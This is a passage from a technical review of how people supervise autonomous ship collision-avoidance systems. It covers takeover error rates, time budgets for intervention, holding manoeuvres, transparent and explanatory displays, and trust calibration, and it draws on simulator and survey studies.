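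Some of the needless takeovers seem less serious given the officers' reasons. Several said they agreed that own ship had to act but wanted to do it at once, and one took over after 15 seconds. A button to start the system's manoeuvre immediately would have dealt with those cases without anyone having to steer. The missed takeovers may also have been less serious than they sound, since Madsen and colleagues report that none of the flawed plans would have caused a collision. However, the researchers left for later work the case where a supervisor is most needed, which is when the system misses a ship altogether.

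### Why most takeovers may be needless

Half of the plans in the fjord experiment required a takeover. A system that failed that often would never be certified, so the scores need to be converted for a system that is nearly always right. As an illustration, suppose that the system's plan is wrong in one of every 100 alerts, and that the supervisor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 70 per cent.

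Over 10,000 alerts, the system proposes 100 bad manoeuvres and 9,900 good ones. The supervisor takes over in 70 of the bad cases and, by mistake, in 2,970 of the good ones. Only 70 of the 3,040 takeovers, or 2.3 per cent, are needed. Most takeovers are unnecessary because bad manoeuvres are rare, as they were for the supervisor whose objections were right only one time in 12.

To work out whether such a supervisor makes the ship safer, let $e$ be the share of alerts in which the system is wrong, $g$ the amount by which a needed takeover reduces the chance of an accident, and $b$ the amount by which a needless takeover increases it. The supervisor lowers the total risk if

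$$e \times \text{sensitivity} \times g \;>\; (1-e)\times(1-\text{specificity})\times b$$

and raises it if the inequality points the other way. With the figures above, the left side is 0.007*g* and the right side is 0.297*b*, so a needed takeover has to remove more than 42 times as much risk as a needless one adds.

| System wrong in | Takeovers that are needed | How many times larger *g* must be than *b* |
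|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 alerts | 70% | 0.4 |
| 1 of 10 alerts | 21% | 3.9 |
| 1 of 100 alerts | 2.3% | 42 |

A ratio of 42 may be achievable. If a bad plan leads to a collision half the time when nobody intervenes and one time in ten when somebody does, *g* is 40 percentage points. The supervisor then helps as long as fewer than about one needless takeover in 106 ends in a collision. This condition should hold easily in open water with one other ship, where an officer who takes over needlessly will usually make a good turn. It might not hold in a fjord with three ferries and a cruise ship. Nobody has measured *b*, and the two close-quarters situations in scenario 5 are a reason to measure it.

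These percentages can change for the same person. A supervisor who rarely sees a bad plan will probably take over less readily than the officers in the fjord did, which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. With a specificity of 95 per cent and the same sensitivity, *g* would need to be only seven times *b*. But if the supervisor reaches that specificity by hardly ever objecting, the drop in sensitivity removes much of the gain.

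The supervisor's reason for taking over matters more than their readiness to do it. A supervisor who sees a wooden boat on the planned track, and sees that it isn't on the system's list, has evidence that the system lacks, so taking over is very likely to be right even if the system is wrong only once in 1,000 alerts. A supervisor who merely finds the plan odd has much weaker evidence, and at that error rate the plan is probably fine. A sensible instruction would be to take over when they can name a hazard that the plan fails to deal with, and otherwise to watch closely. This would miss some bad plans, particularly those whose faults are hard to put into words.

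### The time budget

Time limits how much of this weighing anyone can do. In the open-water crossing example, the ships start four miles apart and close at 0.283 miles a minute. If own ship turns 40 degrees to starboard after *t* minutes, the CPA in miles is

$$\text{CPA}(t) = (4 - 0.283\,t)\times\sin 20^\circ \approx 1.37 - 0.097\,t$$

Every minute of delay reduces the closest point of approach (CPA) by about a tenth of a mile. To keep a CPA of one mile, own ship has to turn within about 3.8 minutes, although the collision is 14.1 minutes away. In that time, the supervisor must notice the alert, find out what is going on, decide what to do, and get the ship to turn. The next table gives illustrative times for a supervisor at the console, for the same supervisor when the alert comes two minutes late, and for a master who has to come to the bridge.

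| Stage | At the console | At the console, late alert | Master called to the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.25 min | 2.25 min | 0 min |
| Orientation | 1.5 min | 1.5 min | 3.1 min |
| Decision | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Manoeuvre | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 1.0 min |
| Total | 3.25 min | 5.25 min | 4.6 min |
| CPA after a 40-degree turn | 1.05 miles | 0.86 miles | 0.92 miles |

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about calls from the officer of the watch, reasoning that a master who gets such a call is in much the same position as a person who takes over from an automatic system. In their most stressful call, the masters needed on average 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late to act. In their most recent call, they needed 3.2 minutes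 and had 10.3.

The time allowed for a takeover should not be based on the average, even though the averages suggest a comfortable margin. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the slowest said ten. Years of experience made no difference to the answers. The masters were also recalling events that may have happened long ago, and those who remember being slow may prefer not to say so. A shore operator would not have to climb stairs to the bridge, but would also have no colleague there to explain the problem. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms and messages effective.

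Few direct measurements are available to compare with the survey. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, so this figure is best read as a minimum.

If the supervisor overruns the time budget in this example, the ship can still pass a mile clear by making a larger turn of 60 degrees, provided the turn starts within 7.1 minutes and there is room to starboard. Near a shoal there may not be enough room, and slowing down instead takes most of the remaining time.

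A supervisor who waits to see what the system does may not notice that the time available for taking over is running out. If the system is due to turn after three minutes and fails to, the supervisor has 48 seconds left to notice, decide and turn the ship. A system that announces early when it will act therefore gives its supervisor more time to decide than one that waits for the last efficient moment, even if both would make the same turn.

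### Asking for help earlier

The simplest way to give the master more time is to raise the alert sooner. To leave room for a response that takes *T* minutes, the system must alert the master when the ships are still 2.92 + 0.283*T* miles apart. That distance is 4.2 miles for the master in the table and 6.2 miles for the slowest master in the survey, assuming the same allowance for decision and manoeuvre.

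Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they look, however. If the system's estimate of the other ship's course is off by three degrees, its predicted position is wrong by 0.15 miles after 14 minutes and by 0.30 miles after 28. Many ships that seem to be on a collision course half an hour ahead will also turn at the next waypoint in their passage plan, so earlier alerts are more often false alarms. The researchers in Norway chose to give one to two minutes' notice because they expected much earlier alerts to produce many false and missed alarms. That is less than the 3.25 minutes in the table, and short notice does hurt performance. Veitch and colleagues found that ferry supervisors performed worse with 20 seconds' notice than with 60.

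False alarms also change how people treat true ones, and a true alarm that clears by itself looks false. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reconstructed the events from interim reports. Between five and nine that morning, the ship's generators gave 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Each cleared within a few seconds, and the ship carried on. In the afternoon the generators shut down, and the ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted them.

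A system could give two signals, an early, quiet notice that an encounter may develop and a later one that a decision is needed. The first would let a supervisor start looking at the situation without committing to anything. This would work less well for someone supervising six ships, who would have an early notice from at least one of them much of the time.

### Keeping the system within limits it can recognise

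Another remedy is constrained autonomy, described in *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface* (2021), in which the designer lets the system act alone only within limits that the system can recognise. If the ship approaches one of these limits, the system calls the supervisor while there is still time for a proper response. *Learning to Swim* (2021) similarly proposes defining a ship's level of autonomy by the conditions it is designed for and its navigational specifications.

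For the crossing example, the limits might be visibility of at least three miles, no more than two ships with a predicted CPA under one mile, and at least two miles of deep water to starboard. The system can measure or look up all of these. If the supervisor's slowest acceptable response is five minutes, the designer then has to show that the system always gives five minutes' warning before it runs out of safe options. The supervisor doesn't have to watch a working system constantly in case it fails without notice, because it is designed to cope within the limits and to call the supervisor when conditions fall outside them.

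The promised warning depends on the list of limits being complete. The wooden boat with a weak echo breaks none of the three limits above. Visibility is good, there is one other ship and the water is deep, so the system continues without giving a warning. A ship can also cross a limit too suddenly for five minutes' warning, for instance by running into a fog bank.

With tight limits, a system would call the supervisor for every second encounter in coastal waters, and a company that had planned on one supervisor for several ships would need nearly one for each. The company may be tempted to loosen the limits until the calls are manageable, even though the number of calls a supervisor can handle has no bearing on what the software can do safely.

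Porathe would let the limits vary with the supervisor. He describes operator readiness levels, a schedule of how quickly a given operator can be expected to respond at a given time. An operator following one ship through a narrow channel might respond in seconds, while one looking after several ships on the open ocean might need minutes. The system adjusts the timing of its requests for help to the current level. The idea is sound but limited, because a schedule records how ready an operator should be, not how ready they are.

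### Manoeuvres that buy time

If the supervisor can't respond in time, the ship can take a cautious action in the meantime. In the crossing example, own ship could slow from 12 knots to 6. Assuming for simplicity that the speed changes immediately, this moves the closest approach from 14.1 to 17 minutes away and increases the distance between the ships at that point (the CPA). The supervisor can still choose any turn afterwards.

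Christensen and colleagues studied this kind of holding manoeuvre for a small research ferry in a harbour. They based the design on the draft MASS Code, which would require that a person can override the navigation system at any time and that the system doesn't change the voyage plan without approval. When an alert comes, their program marks up to 15 short, straight paths over clear water on a camera image. An AI model that can interpret images picks one of the paths or the option to stay put. The ferry acts on that choice, at one knot if it moves, until the operator takes the joystick or the alert clears. If the model returns no answer, the ferry holds its position.

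The 40 test scenes showed diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs, with ten scenes of each. An image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people marked which paths they found acceptable in each scene and which was best. The best of the 2025 models chose an acceptable path in 68 per cent of scenes and one of the favourites in 48 per cent, taking about 16 seconds per scene. Always staying put was acceptable in 45 per cent of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 50 per cent. With only 40 scenes, the margin of error on the model's 68 per cent runs from 52 to 80 per cent, which overlaps with the margins for both simple rules.

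In the fire scenes, the researchers simulated the effect of the model's choice. On average, the ferry was 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, whereas it would have been 4.3 metres nearer if it had kept its course. The best results raised this average considerably, since the change ranged from 0.9 metres nearer to 19.5 metres further away. The models did worst on diver flags, which are small and which they often overlooked or mistook for ordinary buoys. A model that misses the flag may choose a path right beside the divers. Newer models may well recognise objects better.

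The researchers also tested the whole sequence in five runs on the water, with a real operator ashore taking over by joystick. The sequence worked, but they triggered the alerts by hand, and the model they used took about 30 seconds to choose. That delay is acceptable for a ferry starting from rest, but a ship at 12 knots would cover 185 metres before the holding manoeuvre began.

A cargo ship has harder choices than a small ferry, because most cargo ships can't hold their position and even slowing down may break the rules. Suppose own ship has just turned 40 degrees to pass behind the westbound ship, the stand-on vessel, with a CPA of 1.37 miles. If the westbound ship's system then loses confidence and halves the ship's speed as a holding manoeuvre, the CPA falls to 0.77 miles. This precaution removes nearly half the room that own ship's officer had made. For a stand-on vessel early in an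 encounter, the best holding manoeuvre may be to keep its course and speed and call for help.

The *Viking Sky* also shows how an action that protects machinery can endanger the ship. Its generators shut down automatically to prevent damage, and apparently nobody on board could postpone the shutdown until the ship reached sheltered water half an hour away. Porathe argues that the crew should have had that choice.

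### A display for fast orientation

Orientation takes the largest share of the time budget in the table, so it is the natural place to save time. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe (2021) proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a screen that opens by itself when the system raises an alarm. It has to show the present situation at a glance, along with the system's interpretation of it and planned action, and give the operator simple ways to overrule the system. The display is meant for decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and Porathe leaves anything that has to happen within seconds to the system.

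The screen shows what the system will do on its own and counts down to when it will act. In a more detailed sketch from 2022, which his 2023 paper reproduces, an icon shows the type of encounter and the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The border colour shows how urgent the situation is, and a small panel gives the weather and whether the rules for restricted visibility apply. The chart shows the system's preferred manoeuvre and the alternatives, and the operator can click an alternative to choose it.

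The system's default action matters as much as the layout. Porathe argues that a system should never hand control of a ship to an unprepared person. He had in mind Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the automatic flight system handed control to a junior pilot. He thinks a system should always have a plan under way and offer the operator the chance to change it, though he admits that this will not always be possible.

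A default also means that if the supervisor is still reading when the countdown ends, the ship carries out a plan that nobody has approved. This is usually fine, since 99 of 100 plans in the base-rate example were good, but the ship would also carry out the bad plan that the supervisor is there to stop. Porathe himself points out a related weakness in the display. If the system hasn't noticed a problem, no screen opens, and if it has misjudged the problem, the screen shows the wrong information and the operator loses time on it.

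More detail about the system's reasoning might help the operator catch a misjudgement. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) aim to help operators do this. However, in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested displays with such detail and saw a tendency towards passive decisions.

Before carrying out a manoeuvre that the operator has clicked on, the display could also work out the resulting CPA for every ship nearby and show any that fall below the limit. The officers in scenario 5 who unknowingly steered into a close-quarters situation might have stopped if they had seen this. Under the draft MASS Code, the system could only warn them, because the operator must be able to override it at all times. Operators may give little weight to a warning from a system they have just decided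 to distrust.

Porathe developed the 2021 concept at a desk during the pandemic, without interviews or tests with operators. Repeating the fjord experiment, with the same eight scenarios and the same experts' verdicts, would be a good way to test it. Half of the officers could see only the planned route, as before, and the other half the full display. The trial should measure whether sensitivity and specificity both rise, because a display that merely made officers more or less willing to take over would raise one at the expense of the other.

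## Showing the supervisor what the system intends and why

The seven officers in the fjord experiment saw the system's planned route but not the reasons for it, and they made the right decision in at most three out of four runs. Designers often respond to such results by adding the reasons to the display, because they assume that a supervisor who understands a plan can better judge whether it is good. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with navigators.

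### What transparency means

Transparency is how far a system shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) point out in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that researchers also use the word in nearly the opposite sense. In that sense, a transparent machine is one the user stops noticing, such as a remote-controlled robot that responds so quickly that its operator feels present at the scene. The cameras and data links in a remote operations centre should be unnoticeable in this way, but the avoidance system has to be noticeable because the supervisor's job is to check it.

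An engineer debugging an avoidance program also needs to see inside it, but in order to change the code. The engineer can spend a day on one encounter, examining penalty weights, tracker settings and perhaps the workings of a neural network. A printout of the whole calculation would suit that work but be useless to the supervisor, who can't change the code and has a minute or two to decide whether to let one particular manoeuvre go ahead.

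Jose and colleagues built explanations for a penalty-based avoidance program. A penalty of 40 means nothing to a navigator, so they translated the penalties into terms navigators already use, such as the CPA, the number of the relevant COLREGs rule, or the change of course.

Papers differ in how they use "transparency" and "explainability". *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* treats "explainable AI" and "automation transparency" as synonyms. Jose and colleagues, following Endsley, use "transparency" for what the system perceives and does, and "explainability" for the objectives behind it. The definition above covers both, since it includes the "why". Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, add the practical requirement that alternative decisions should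 be easy to carry out. Understanding a bad plan doesn't help the supervisor much if there isn't time to replace it.

### Three layers on a radar screen

The task analysis of supervision produced a long, unranked list of things a supervisor may need to know. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the list into three layers and drew them over an ordinary radar picture. In their example, a head-on meeting, the first layer shows own ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps, with the letters GW for "give way". A panel beside the radar picture shows the present and next actions, including speed. The supervisor can see from this that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

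That is enough for a supervisor to raise some objections. For example, Rule 8 calls for a turn that the other ship will readily notice, and the supervisor may well think 12 degrees is too small.

The second layer adds the system's analysis. The highest-risk ship is marked in red, and another ship that the system took into account when planning the turn is marked in orange. Short labels give the type of encounter and vessel, and a ring around own ship shows where it could manoeuvre within the next six minutes. The third layer adds the inputs, with a green circle around every object the system has detected and a table showing the state of the sensors.

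The wooden boat from the earlier crossing example, which the system had failed to detect, shows what each layer contributes.

| Layer | What it adds | What the supervisor would see of the missed boat |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Planned track, give way or stand on, present and next actions | A track that runs through the boat's position |
| Analysis | Relevant ships, encounter types, room to manoeuvre, factors in choosing a safe speed | No mark on the boat |
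| Sensor inputs | A circle around every detected object, state of the sensors | No circle around the boat |

The second layer leaves the boat unmarked both when the system has failed to detect it and when the system has detected it but judged it irrelevant. The supervisor can tell which has happened only from the third layer.

The layers follow the order in which van de Merwe and colleagues expect a supervisor to ask questions, starting with whether the system can avoid the collision. The clearest evidence that the system has missed an object is therefore in the layer the supervisor opens last. A supervisor who hasn't seen the boat would find nothing in the first two layers to prompt them to open it.

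The researchers refined the display in a workshop with two licensed navigators, who described aloud what they thought the system would do. They were told to set aside how they would have handled the encounter. This is a sensible way to find confusing symbols, but a workshop with two people can't show whether the display improves decisions.

### Thirty-four navigators and sixteen encounters

In a controlled test reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The test used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

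| Change | Situation awareness | Mental workload | Time to understand the system's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| More transparency | Improved | Did not increase | Longer when the display included the reasoning |
| More complex traffic | Worse | Worse | Longer |

Complex traffic was harmful at every level of transparency, except in its effect on the second level of situation awareness, which is understanding what things mean. Transparency cancelled that effect, and navigators who could see the system's reasoning understood it well even in complex traffic.

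This is good evidence that navigators can read such a display without being overwhelmed by the additional symbols, but weaker evidence that they understand the situation around the ship better. The improvement at the second level concerned the system's reasoning, and we would expect people who could see that reasoning to know more about it than people who couldn't. A navigator could score well by correctly reporting that the system had classified the water ahead as clear, even if it wasn't.

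The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, which matters a great deal for the reading time. In the illustrative time budget for the crossing example, a supervisor at the console needed 3.25 minutes, and own ship had to turn within 3.8 minutes to keep a CPA of one mile, which left 33 seconds. An extra 20 seconds to read the reasoning would fit within that margin, but an extra minute would reduce the CPA to about 0.96 miles. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful in time-critical applications.

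The material also limits what the results can show. The navigators judged still images, so they couldn't watch a bearing stay steady or compare what the system had announced with what the ship then did. They also hadn't just spent hours on an uneventful watch. The researchers prepared a stock of 70 traffic situations, which two other licensed navigators checked. In these, own ship was in direct conflict with only one other ship at a time, and never had to give way to one while standing on for another. In the complex situations, obstacles such as a buoy or a third ship blocked some of the possible turns.

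The stock contained no grounding conflicts, bad weather or technical failures. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a supervisor would notice that a turn led onto a shoal, that fog had brought Rule 19 into force, or that a radar had stopped working. These are some of the moments when a supervisor is most useful. The limit of one conflict at a time also matters, because the officers in the fjord did worst when several ships were involved.

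### A moving test in the simulator

Madsen and colleagues studied the question in a simulator, with nautical students and licensed navigators. They designed several transparency layers, using labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. To measure awareness, they used the situation awareness global assessment technique, in which the experimenter stops the simulation at unannounced moments and asks participants what is happening. Unlike a questionnaire given afterwards, this method doesn't rely on participants' own judgement of what they knew.

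The participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee events. This makes sense for supervisors, who have to judge a manoeuvre before the ship makes it. But the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

If "passive" means that people let the system's plan run, a richer display could reduce needless takeovers but also lead supervisors to miss more necessary ones. Over a year of mostly sound plans, the display would look like a success, because supervisors would interfere less and most of the manoeuvres they left alone would turn out well. The problem would appear only when a plan was bad and the supervisor didn't take over.

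### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

An officer who disagrees with a plan usually has another in mind. "Why is it slowing down?" often means "Why is it slowing down when I would have turned?" A contrastive explanation answers the second question by comparing the system's choice with a particular alternative. Jose and colleagues built a program that generates such explanations, and in 2026 they tested it with four experienced officers.

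Their avoidance program adds up seven separate penalties for each manoeuvre, for such things as collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the planned course. To compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, the explanation program first finds the penalties on which the chosen manoeuvre does better:

$$F_{\text{exp}}=\{\,f : f(\text{chosen}) < f(\text{alternative})\,\}$$

The system then picks the penalty with the largest difference, translates it into a navigator's terms and inserts the result into a prepared sentence. It gives the supervisor one reason for each comparison to keep the text short. One comparison is with the original route, and the other is with the best manoeuvre of some recognisable kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.

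In the shoal variant of the crossing example, own ship has to give way to the westbound ship, but a shoal line lies one mile to starboard. Suppose the system chooses to slow from 12 knots to 6 without turning. The penalties below are invented for illustration. The program by Jose and colleagues has no penalty for grounding, so a designer would have to add one.

| Penalty | Slow to 6 knots (chosen) | Keep course and speed | Turn 40° at 12 knots | Turn 20° at 6 knots |
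|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 22 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Change of speed | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Change of course | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 100 | 140 | 75 |

Slowing down does better than keeping course and speed only on collision risk, so the supervisor would read that it gives a CPA of 1.26 miles instead of zero. Slowing down does better than the 40-degree turn on both grounding and change of course. The difference in grounding is larger, so the supervisor would read that the turn puts the ship aground after 7.8 minutes, before the ships have passed each other. This would give an officer who was about to take over and turn to starboard a very good reason not to.

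The comparison with the 20-degree turn at 6 knots is less clear-cut. The program would correctly report that slowing down without turning keeps own ship 1.00 mile from the shoal instead of 0.50. But the turn would give a larger CPA, 1.57 miles instead of 1.26, and the other ship would notice it sooner. The explanation leaves out both points because the formula selects only penalties that are lower for the chosen manoeuvre, so every explanation the method produces supports the system's plan.

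An officer who wants to challenge the plan also needs to see the penalties on which the alternative does better. The program has already calculated them, so a designer could add the strongest point against the plan with little extra work. In this example, the display would show "0.50 miles further from the shoal" beside "0.31 miles closer to the other ship", and the officer could weigh one against the other.

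Neither list would reveal an error in the calculation itself. If the program assumed that the ship would lose speed at once, the display would show a CPA of 1.26 miles, but the actual CPA would be about 0.82 miles if the ship took ten minutes to slow down.

### Four officers and sixteen decisions

The officers in the study held, or had held, management-level certificates. Each watched four recorded encounters on a simulated ferry route, two with one other vessel and two with several, and chose whether to accept or decline the system's manoeuvre. Explanations appeared before the manoeuvre began, because the program simulated the encounter forward in five-second steps until the first change of course or speed. The officers could pause and rewind.

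The four participants accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. All four accepted the first two, three declined the third, and one declined the last. In the third, two vessels approached head-on, and the three who declined wanted to call the other vessels and then make a manoeuvre that broke one of the COLREGs. A reason such as "the alternative breaks the rules" isn't enough to persuade an officer who intends to agree on an exception by radio.

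On scales from 0 to 10, the officers were generally positive about the explanations and about having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the information was enough to accept or decline a plan, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested extra workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

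One officer thought alternatives with reduced speed were unnecessary, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other unless they have to. That is reasonable in open water, and the trials had no grounding hazards. Beside the shoal, however, a plan to slow down needs the most explanation, because officers seldom choose it.

With only four participants, the study is too small to measure a benefit, though it can suggest improvements. It had no comparison group without explanations, and it didn't score the decisions as right or wrong. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots, in which a poor choice is far easier to correct than in a loaded cargo ship. The avoidance program also received the exact positions of the other vessels, so no officer saw an explanation based on wrong positions. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have raised the ratings, and that further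 work is needed to establish whether explanations help officers make the right choice.

### From understanding to intervention

The case for transparent displays has the form of a short argument:

1. Showing supervisors the system's reasoning improves their understanding.
2. Better understanding improves their interventions.
3. Transparent displays therefore make supervision safe.

Researchers have tested the first premise most directly, and the experiment with 34 navigators supports it for still images. Results elsewhere are less consistent. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 experiments, about half of them military and none on ships. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found no effect. In one, people were equally well informed whether a robot explained its turn by mentioning only an obstacle or added that it was turning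 to avoid a collision, presumably because they had already worked that out.

In one experiment in the review, transparency improved participants' answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. The officers in the fjord who said they understood the system were no more accurate than the rest, which lends some support to this suggestion.

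The best evidence for the second premise comes from other fields. In six of the review's 17 experiments, people responded to a machine's proposals, much as a supervisor responds to a planned manoeuvre. In three of those six, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones when they could see more of the machine's reasoning, so the displays did more than make them readier to agree. None of the 17 experiments found that transparency made such decisions less accurate.

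*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* describes an experiment in which participants directed unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first and a second plan. The agent was wrong in three out of eight missions. Participants performed better when the agent was more transparent.

However, an agent that is wrong so often keeps people alert. Participants in that experiment saw a bad recommendation every few minutes and could learn to recognise one, whereas a ship's supervisor might not see one for months and may have stopped reading the reasons by then. Twelve of the 17 experiments also relied on students or other non-experts from outside the profession concerned, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

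These experiments also don't show that understanding caused the improvement in decisions. Only five of the 17 measured awareness, workload and performance together. Three of those five found some gain in performance, with awareness the same or better and workload the same or lower. If performance improves while awareness stays the same, the display may be helping in some other way, such as by drawing attention to the right part of the screen.

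A supervisor also has to look at the display and have time to act, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose a supervisor looks in time for half of the bad plans, understands the problem in 70 per cent of those cases, and intervenes correctly in 80 per cent of the cases they understand. They would correct 28 per cent of the bad plans. A display that raised understanding to 90 per cent would increase this to 36 per cent, while getting the supervisor to look in time in every case, with the old display, would increase it to 56 per cent.

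### When the machine runs the whole procedure

The most serious evidence against assuming that transparency will work on a ship comes from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed control room operators. In the first two, the displays showed what automatic controllers were doing to individual plant components, often beside the component on the screen. Operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the work less complex.

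In the third experiment, the automation took over the procedure for starting up the plant, and separate displays showed its past and present actions. The earlier benefits disappeared. According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators' awareness and workload did not change, and they detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks than without the displays. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to this kind of automation.

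An avoidance system is most like the third case, because it carries out a whole procedure, from detection to steering, and its supervisor has to monitor both the traffic and the software. The review suggests that the operators may have been unable to follow the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Similarly, a supervisor at sea who is studying the system's reasoning could miss a boat outside the window.

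The layered display for ships puts its symbols on the radar picture, so the supervisor sees the traffic and the system's reasoning in one place. This removes one possible cause of the failure in the nuclear experiment. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the displays, so it can't show which mattered more. If the main difficulty is keeping track of two things at once, moving the symbols will only partly help.

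### Clutter, and what to leave out

Putting everything on the radar picture clutters it. With 20 ships in view, the third layer draws 20 labelled circles on top of the echoes, vectors and planned track. The experiment with 34 navigators found no increase in workload, but a busy strait has more than one conflict at a time. Designers usually propose showing less by default. The supervisor could then open the layers one at a time, or ask for an explanation only when a plan looks odd.

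The four officers who spoke to Jose and colleagues had mixed views on when explanations should appear, which fits with showing them on request. But supervisors will ask for an explanation when something looks wrong, and they may not ask when the system has missed an object, because its plan can still look normal.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support* proposes that the display adapt by itself. The review draws on 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025, which remained after 98 duplicates and 15 out-of-scope records were removed from the 213 its search found. A study could qualify by dealing with remote operators, trust, interfaces, safety testing or regulation, so the 100 studies shouldn't be counted as 100 experiments in favour of transparency.

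In the proposed framework, the system estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when. The review's methods for measuring that state include recordings of brain activity. An operator under heavy load would get a short warning and the recommended action, while one with time to spare would get the full reasoning. The aim is to reduce overload and speed up takeovers.

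An adaptive display could save seconds, but it would make missing information ambiguous. On the third layer, a boat without a circle is one the system hasn't detected. If the software can also remove circles when it estimates that the supervisor is busy, the supervisor can't tell whether the system has missed a boat or hidden its circle. A designer could avoid this by letting the software adapt the explanations while the supervisor controls the marks on detected objects.

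### Convincing explanations of wrong decisions

A system that hasn't detected the wooden boat can still correctly explain that its 40-degree turn complies with Rule 15 and increases the CPA with the westbound ship from zero to 1.37 miles. But the turn also takes own ship over the boat. The explanation omits the boat because the software calculates it from the same list of objects as the plan.

Such an explanation may be worse than none. An officer shown only the planned track might look along it to work out what the system was doing, and notice the boat, but would have less cause to look after reading a sound reason for the turn.

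The sensor layer allows a supervisor to find an object the system has missed by comparing the display with the view outside. But a missing mark is harder to notice than one that is present, and the supervisor would have to check for one in every encounter, even though the system's list of objects is nearly always complete. A supervisor ashore would also need a camera picture without the system's marks on it to make the comparison.

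Researchers could measure how often supervisors notice a missing object by deleting one real object from the system's list in a few of a long series of encounters, and counting how many people notice before the ship turns. Half the participants would see the explanations and half only the planned track. If the group with explanations found fewer of the deleted objects, designers would have to show the sensor layer first, or make the supervisor confirm what lies along the new course before the reasons appear.

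## Trust in the system and the loss of seamanship skills

A supervisor who has read a hundred sound explanations from the system will probably read the next one less carefully. This is reasonable if the system still works as well as it did before, but dangerous if the ship has just entered an area with small wooden boats that its radar barely detects. Trust is calibrated when the supervisor's reliance on the system matches how well it performs in the current conditions.

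### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude: a person expects a machine to help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the resulting behavior, such as letting a plan run without checking the sensors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on a faulty automated navigation system. They didn't intervene as the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them.

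Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An officer who trusts the system may still steer by hand because there is no time to switch it on, and one who distrusts it may let its plan run because three other ships need attention. A questionnaire about whether the system is dependable therefore measures only trust. To measure reliance, researchers have to record which plans officers accept and include some bad plans, because otherwise an officer who accepts every plan would get a perfect score.

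Calibration also depends on how closely trust follows changes in the system's performance. Suppose a system fails in one of 1,000 encounters in open water and in one of 20 among small wooden boats. If 100 of every 1,000 encounters are among such boats, the system will fail on average 0.9 times in open water and five times among the boats. The supervisor has time to check the system's list of objects against the view outside in only 100 of these encounters. Those checks would cover about 0.6 of the 5.9 failures if spread evenly, but five if made only among the small boats. Supervisors who check in these different ways could still give the same answer on a trust questionnaire, because the system is right 99.4 per cent of the time overall.

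### Nineteen navigators and an adviser

*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision support system made by Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed to avoid collisions and groundings, but the officer has to make them. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had 19 Swedish navigators use AIM in a bridge simulator. Each navigator went through three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, while other participants steered the two ships nearby.

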